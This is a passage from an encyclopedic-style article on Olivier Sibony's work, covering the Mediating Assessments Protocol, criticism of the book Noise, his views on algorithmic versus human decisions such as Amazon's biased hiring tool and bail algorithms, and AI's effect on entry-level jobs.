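In 2021 Sibony told HEC Paris that these methods were "highly effective", even though nobody can know which errors they have prevented. Kahneman was more cautious, telling Frueh (2022) in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* that "a fair amount of that is speculative" and that researchers had yet to test it, although indirect evidence supported it. He thought the book premature and said he would have waited 20 years if he hadn't been in his eighties. The statistician Andrew Gelman is harsher in *Gaurav Sood’s review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al.*, agreeing with Sood that the topic deserves a book but that the recommendations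 rest on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies. Kahneman's caution seems to fit the evidence better than Sibony's confidence, at least for the procedures as a package, though the benefit of averaging independent judgements follows from the mathematics.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

The most detailed decision hygiene technique is the Mediating Assessments Protocol, in which people make separate assessments independently before anyone gives an overall judgement. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony took the idea from job interviews. An interviewer who just chats with a candidate forms an impression within minutes, asks questions that confirm it and changes it too slowly. The three think a board does much the same when it considers an acquisition.

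They describe a venture capital firm, "VC Co.", that rebuilt its process along these lines. Suppose a start-up that makes inspection drones asks the firm for money.

1. VC Co. has already agreed on what it will assess. Its list includes the founders, whom it judges separately on problem-solving, technical expertise, resilience and open-mindedness, and how well a start-up could defend its advantage over competitors. Some questions are make-or-break and come first. If the drones don't fly reliably, nothing else matters.
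2. The team assesses each item on its own evidence. Someone who has just watched an impressive demonstration will be tempted to rate the founders highly too, so the team uses meetings, track records and reference checks for the founders and keeps the demonstration out of it.
3. The team gives each item a percentile score. It keeps a list of the dozens of founders it has met and asks whether this one belongs with the best five or six or in the second quartile. Suppose she is at the 90th percentile for technical expertise but only the 40th for resilience. In a written report, both might have appeared as "strong".
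4. The investment committee reviews the scores one by one. Nobody may offer a summary of why the start-up is a good investment until all the scores are on display. The exception is a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud, which ends the discussion at once.
5. The committee discusses the investment as a whole and decides. Members can now use their intuition, and no formula tells them how much the founder's weak score for resilience should count.

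Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights because executives dislike them and the criteria can interact. A resilient co-founder, for example, might make up for a low score on another criterion. But two committees with identical scores could still reach opposite decisions, so the protocol leaves some noise in the last step.

The evidence for structured interviews is good. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, had interviewers score recruits on six traits separately. The simple average of these scores predicted performance better than an interviewer's overall impression had. An intuitive rating made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction. Dozens of later studies have also found that structured interviews lead to more accurate hiring decisions than unstructured ones. But Kahneman told Frueh that neither kind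 predicts job success very well.

None of these studies tested the protocol on strategic decisions. An employer can hire hundreds of people by each method and compare how they perform, but few companies make enough acquisitions to do the same. The direct evidence in the 2019 article comes from people at VC Co., who said the protocol saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. There was no comparison group, and according to the article, "quantitative effects will take years to assess". A company could reasonably try the protocol before those effects are known, since a team that already writes a report on a deal only has to add a score to each chapter.

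### Reception and objections

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) presented their argument in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, published in the New York Times three days before *Noise* came out on 18 May 2021. The book soon reached the bestseller lists. Steven Brill admired it in his New York Times review, "For a Fairer World, It's Necessary First to Cut Through the 'Noise'", which some lists wrongly attribute to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. The Guardian's reviewer, Caroline Criado Perez, called the book "half-baked", and the reviewer for strategy+business thought it spent more space "admiring the problem than solving it".

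Gelman and the writer Michael Blastland objected that the idea wasn't new, since statisticians had long separated bias from variance. The economist Andreas Ortmann made the same point about psychology. They have a good case. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes an older method, the lens model, which separates error from imperfect information from error caused by using the information inconsistently. Researchers who used it typically found that inconsistency limited judgement more than cognitive bias did, which is close to what Kahneman suspected. Doctors have also studied noise, under names such as "inter-rater reliability", according to *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*.

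Kahneman's reply is that organisations and the public neglect noise, even though the mathematics is old. Nobody at the insurance company had known about the problem. This is a fair defence of writing the book for managers, but it is less convincing for researchers, especially as Kahneman also told Frueh that he was 80 "when I had that idea".

Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, worried that reducing noise would also reduce diversity of thought and push decisions towards a "sterile central average". Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reply that they define noise as *unwanted* variability, which excludes differences of opinion between film reviewers. Kahneman also wanted committees to include people with different backgrounds and knowledge. He told Cowen that noise is useful when some process then selects the best results, as in evolution, and otherwise only does harm. Insurers can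 do little of this selection, because underwriters never find out whether a premium was right.

*When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* complicates this with a more recent simulation, in which simulated people who received noisy advice fell back on their earlier beliefs. That helps if the advice is biased and their own beliefs are better, but does harm if the advice is good.

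Another objection is that uniform rules deny people individual treatment. American judges raised this objection to the mandatory sentencing ranges that followed a 1984 law. The ranges reduced the differences between judges, but the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. According to strategy+business, the disparity then doubled. Kahneman told Nesterak that judges were happier after the change.

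When Frueh raised the objection, Sibony replied that judges should always be free to act on a deal-breaker, a single fact that clearly changes the case. He thought that smaller details mostly led judges astray, because judges gave them the wrong weight. This reply draws on research into prediction, where later events show who was right, but no later event shows whether a sentence was just. Sibony and his co-authors have a stronger answer, which is that a sentence can depend on which judge the defendant happens to get. If Baker would have given the fraudster seven years and Adams three, the difference has nothing to do with the fraudster. They also accept that some noise should remain, because strict rules can throw away useful information and people need to feel that they are exercising judgement. Kahneman saw a real risk of demoralisation and bureaucracy.

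Blastland also objects to squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. Suppose a town needs a flood wall five metres high, and engineers' estimates follow a bell curve around 4.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 66% of the estimates are too low. If the engineers reduce their noise to a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.05, but about 98% of the estimates are now too low and the town is more likely to flood.

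Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein reply that people should first estimate as accurately as possible and then, when deciding, allow for the consequences of being wrong. If the town adds half a metre to the engineers' estimate, the wall is too low about 27% of the time with the noisy estimates and about 0.1% of the time with the consistent ones. This works as long as someone adds the margin. A company that reduces its noise without considering which kind of error would ruin it could end up worse off.

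## His views on algorithms and AI as decision-makers

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that even crude rules often predict better than experts, mainly because a rule always gives the same answer to the same case. An algorithm here is any fixed rule that turns inputs into a judgement, from a score worked out on paper to a machine-learning model.

Suppose the best forecast of a manager's performance gives 60% of the weight to technical skill and 40% to leadership. A candidate who scores 80 on technical skill and 60 on leadership should get 72. A simple rule that weights the two equally always gives her 70, which is only two points too low. An expert who knows the right weights, but whose judgement varies by up to ten points from day to day, might give her anything from 62 to 82.

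In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020), a study that *Noise* relies on, Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel tested how crude such a rule can be. They took three samples of job candidates whom experts had assessed and generated 10,000 scoring rules with random weights. In two of the samples, every random rule predicted the candidates' later performance better than the experts had. In the third, 77% did. Since the weights were random, the rules probably did better because they treated every candidate alike. But they were better only at combining information about the candidates, which somebody still had to collect.

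Sibony gave another reason in *Automation Is Not Elimination*, an interview with Yeranossian (2026) on 19 June 2026. To build a simple hiring algorithm, a company has to list its criteria and weight each one, and he thinks this alone improves its decisions "massively". Yu and Kuncel's result suggests that the weights matter less than he implies, though choosing sensible criteria may still matter a great deal.

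He complained in the same interview that most AI vendors tell companies to skip this work and let the software learn from their past decisions. He conceded only that this approach would be no worse than deciding by gut feeling, and cheaper and faster.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon once built a tool that learned from its past hiring in this way, and the tool favoured men. Sibony discussed it in *On decision-making in HR*, an interview with the German consultancy Kienbaum. The interview is undated but refers to *Noise* as his latest book, so it probably dates from between 2021 and 2024.

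Sibony accepts that any algorithm trained on biased data will be biased. He thinks Amazon was still wrong to scrap its hiring tool, because that meant going back to the recruiters whose bias the tool had copied. A company can run an algorithm on a million cases, measure its bias, find the source and correct it. It can't do this with a recruiter who sees ten people a week, since no one sends the same ten people to a hundred other recruiters for comparison.

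Sibony told Kienbaum that Amazon dropped the tool because of the scandal and could have fixed it very easily. But according to the news report that made the tool public, Jeffrey Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Reuters, 2018), Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, more than a year before the report was published. Its engineers had stopped the tool from penalising particular terms but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people. Sibony's general point still holds, because Amazon did find the bias by examining the tool, but finding a bias is easier than removing it.

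The best objection to Sibony's view is that a biased algorithm applies its bias to everyone. He concedes much of this. He says that even a very sexist recruiter will occasionally hire a woman, perhaps because she reminds him of his sister, while an algorithm trained to imitate that recruiter will hire men every time. He adds that the algorithm is "just as biased on average". That is true of its scores, but its hires are more biased than the recruiter's.

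Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified, but recruiters score the woman five points lower on average. If each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of five points, the woman still scores higher about 24% of the time. An algorithm with the same five-point bias and no noise never picks her. By the error equation, the algorithm is a clear improvement, since the mean squared error of the gap between the two scores falls from 75 to 25, but it is much worse for the woman. If she applied to ten companies with independent recruiters like these, and faced an equally qualified man each time, she would have about a 94% chance of at least one offer. If all ten companies used the same algorithm, she would have no chance of an offer.

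So removing noise from a biased process can increase discrimination until someone removes the bias too. Sibony's case depends on companies testing their algorithms before using them and acting on the results. His verdict on the vendors also looks generous, because software that learns from past decisions could be worse than gut feeling for the people those decisions disadvantaged.

Repairing an algorithm also means deciding what it should achieve. Sibony told Kienbaum that courts could use an algorithm to jail far fewer people with no more crime, or to prevent far more crime without jailing more people. He was probably thinking of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York. They estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% at the same jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in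 crime. People have to choose between these aims, and society might also want racial equality among the people it jails, even if that means achieving less of the other two. Sibony thinks people find such trade-offs very uncomfortable, and leaving decisions to human judges lets everyone avoid spelling them out.

### Who gets the blame

Many organisations let people overrule algorithms. Sibony sees a problem with this because people are blamed for only some of their mistakes.

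He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail. If she releases a defendant whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, she will look foolish if he commits another crime. If she jails one it rated as low-risk, nobody will ever know whether she was wrong, because he can't show that he would have behaved. A loan officer is in the same position, since people can see when a loan goes bad but not when a rejected applicant would have repaid.

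Suppose an algorithm recommends jail for 300 of 1,000 defendants, but the judge would release 40 of those 300 and jail 40 of the other 700. If she always follows her own opinion, she still jails 300 people. If she overrules the algorithm only to jail more people, because that is the safe choice for her, she jails 340. The judge and algorithm together are then harsher than either would be alone.

This matters because the law often requires a person to take part. Barot (2024), in *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides*, a paper from the innovation lab of France's data-protection authority, says the law requires human control to prevent the main risks of automated decisions. She names biases in how much users trust the system as one obstacle to effective control. Blame is a different obstacle, because a judge who knows exactly how reliable the algorithm is might still overrule it in only one direction.

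Sibony doesn't offer Kienbaum a remedy. A bank could approve a small random sample of the loans its officers want to refuse and see how many borrowers repay. It could then judge each officer on all their overrides, not just the few that went badly wrong. Courts have less freedom to experiment. The missing evidence also affects research. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so their figures are less certain than they look.

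### *Faut-il encore décider ?*

Sibony and the entrepreneur Éric Hazan wrote *Faut-il encore décider ?*, whose subtitle translates as "human decision-making in the age of artificial intelligence". Some bibliographies date the book to 2025, but the library record gives 2026. A bookseller's advance listing, under the earlier title *Qui doit décider ?* ("Who should decide?"), gave 21 January 2026 as the planned publication date. The book won the Émile Girardeau Prize, one of 45 distinctions that the Académie des sciences morales et politiques (2026) awarded that year.

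Sibony told Yeranossian that the book is about how AI should change the way people decide, and what they should not let it decide. In *Décider à l'ère de l'IA*, an interview by Berbon (2026) published in L'Express on 26 February, he said that some models already make better decisions than people and will keep improving, so people will have to accept trusting them. They will also have to learn when to delegate and when to stay in charge, he said.

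Much of what Sibony told Yeranossian about delegating to AI depends on whether a question has a correct answer, though he didn't give a formal list of criteria. He thinks AI answers such questions increasingly well, so people add little by answering them too. He also wants people to refuse to use AI where they find it ethically unacceptable, and to take responsibility for any decision they make with it.

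Researchers at MIT CISR, a centre that studies how companies use information systems, drew on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies to develop a matrix that divides decisions between people and AI according to ambiguity and risk. Sibony's test, whether a question has a correct answer, is similar to asking how ambiguous it is, but it leaves out risk. There may be a correct dose of a drug, but a hospital would still want someone to check it. Sibony would presumably agree, since he wants a person to answer for the result, but his interviews don't explain how much checking a risky decision needs.

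Sibony told Yeranossian that people would still be living in the Stone Age if they had refused to rely on things they didn't understand. This is a fair argument for trusting AI when it has a track record. Passengers who can't explain how a plane flies still board one because millions of flights have landed safely, and a company can build up a similar record for a model that screens loans or job applications. It can't easily do so for a model that advises on acquisitions, so Sibony's argument is weakest for the large, rare decisions that he has spent most of his career studying.

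In neither the Kienbaum nor the Yeranossian interview does Sibony discuss AI safety, catastrophic risk or the regulation of AI.

### Entry-level jobs

Yeranossian interviewed Sibony for a series on how AI is changing early careers. Sibony said that people exaggerate the short-term effects, and he explained why with a story about his first job.

Sibony's first project at McKinsey, in the early 1990s, took three months and mainly aimed to find out how many people electrical wholesalers employed. He called them on a landline, and about ten hung up before anyone would talk. He then crossed the country by train for 45-minute meetings. The team concluded that there were large, medium and small wholesalers. Sibony did the sums on a pocket calculator and sketched the charts in pencil for a team of artists to turn into slides. He stuck a page number on each page, exactly one centimetre from the corner.

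Sibony estimates that office software and the internet eliminated 99% of what he did all day. By his account, McKinsey ended up with 20 times as many junior consultants instead of cutting their number to match. Each consultant could do more for a client, so clients got more for their money and bought more advice. Juniors took on more useful work, such as making sure that clients understood the recommendations and carried them out.

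Sibony thinks this is the flaw in most studies of AI and white-collar jobs. Researchers estimate how much of a job AI can do and assume that the same share of the work will disappear. He gives radiology as another example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that hospitals would soon not need new radiologists. Sibony says Hinton was right that AI would read X-rays better than radiologists do, but that hospitals now need more radiologists because they also talk to patients and colleagues.

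The story is good evidence that automating tasks need not remove jobs, but one example can't show how often this happens. McKinsey also grew for other reasons, and the "20 times" is Sibony's own round figure. He says what happened to the junior consultants but not to the artists, whose work the same software could do.

Sibony says automation creates work only if demand is elastic. Suppose automation halves both the time a task takes and its price. If customers then buy three times as much, total hours of work rise by 50%. If they buy only 10% more, hours fall by 45%. In this example, demand has to more than double for automation to create work. Sibony thinks consulting meets the condition. Translating user manuals probably doesn't, because an electronics company needs manuals only for the products it sells. He puts insurance claims processing in the same group as manuals.

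Even there, he doubts that the jobs will go quickly. As a consultant he spent years offering clients safe ways to save money, and many turned them down, often because they didn't want to let people go. He also says managers keep reporting that AI has brought them no measurable profit, although they have every reason to claim that it has. If AI lets employees finish at four instead of five, the company still pays the same salaries until it reorganises the work.

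This argument is stronger for people who already have jobs than for graduates, because a company that dislikes redundancies can stop hiring instead, which hurts young people. Sibony accepts that graduate hiring is falling, but he blames the economy and working from home. He mentions new research, which he calls "not yet compelling", in which working from home explained more of the fall than AI did.

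A study by HEC, Sibony's own school, and the Banque de France found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Eric Boisson président du groupe Zol* (2026). This is a large drop, though far from the end of white-collar work.

The figure alone doesn't show the cause. Boisson, who runs a company that helps others go digital, told the magazine that the most exposed jobs are mainly those done at a computer. Those jobs are also the easiest to do from home, so AI and working from home would affect the same occupations. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare exposed jobs done at home with equally exposed jobs done in the office, and to know how hiring changed in less exposed jobs and among older workers. Sibony may be right about the cause, but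 finding a first job would be just as hard either way.

### RICHES

Sibony ended the June interview with six abilities that he thinks AI will never replace, whose initials spell RICHES.

| | Ability | Sibony's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | Relationships | Buyers who receive millions of AI-written emails will ring someone they know |
| I | Initiative | AI can assess a business idea but can't start the business |
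| C | Curiosity | AI answers questions, but people have to think of them |
| H | Human skills | People work harder for a coach who cares, and a person can sense that a meeting is unhappy with a decision |
| E | Ethics | Somebody has to refuse improper uses and answer for the outcome |
| S | Street-smarts, or common sense | A conference organiser taped down a projector cable so that Sibony wouldn't trip |

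Some of these depend more on what people will accept than on what AI can do. A model might write a perfect sales pitch, and the buyer might still prefer to ring a friend. Responsibility is similar, since a company can't discipline software. Better models won't necessarily change this. But a robot might one day be good enough to tape down a cable.

Sibony includes curiosity because, he says, AI "does not create questions". That claim is too strong, since anyone can ask a chatbot to suggest questions. People may still be better at choosing which questions are worth answering, but that advantage is smaller and not obviously permanent. Sibony admits that thinking of good questions is one of his weak points, and says he is constantly amazed by what other people ask the chatbot Claude.

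*AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, 2026), a policy paper from Sibony's school, similarly predicts that AI will take over routine management while leadership becomes more valuable. It draws on 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists and on assessments by seven AI systems. Executives have an obvious interest in believing the prediction, and AI systems' assessments of their own limits aren't strong evidence either.

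Sibony thinks universities mostly teach and test the wrong things. If free software can answer an exam in three seconds, he would rather ask whether the exam is worth setting than how to stop students from cheating. Young children should still learn to read, write and count, but he isn't sure business students need to pass the same accounting tests. Some skills will fade, as extracting square roots by hand already has, and he wants people to decide calmly which ones matter and for whom.

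Accounting is an awkward example for Sibony because he wants graduates to take responsibility for decisions they make with AI. A manager who can't read a company's accounts will struggle to notice when an AI system has valued the company badly, so she may need accounting to check valuations even if she never has to produce one herself again. Sibony says he has no ready solution for universities and could be wrong about any of the six abilities.
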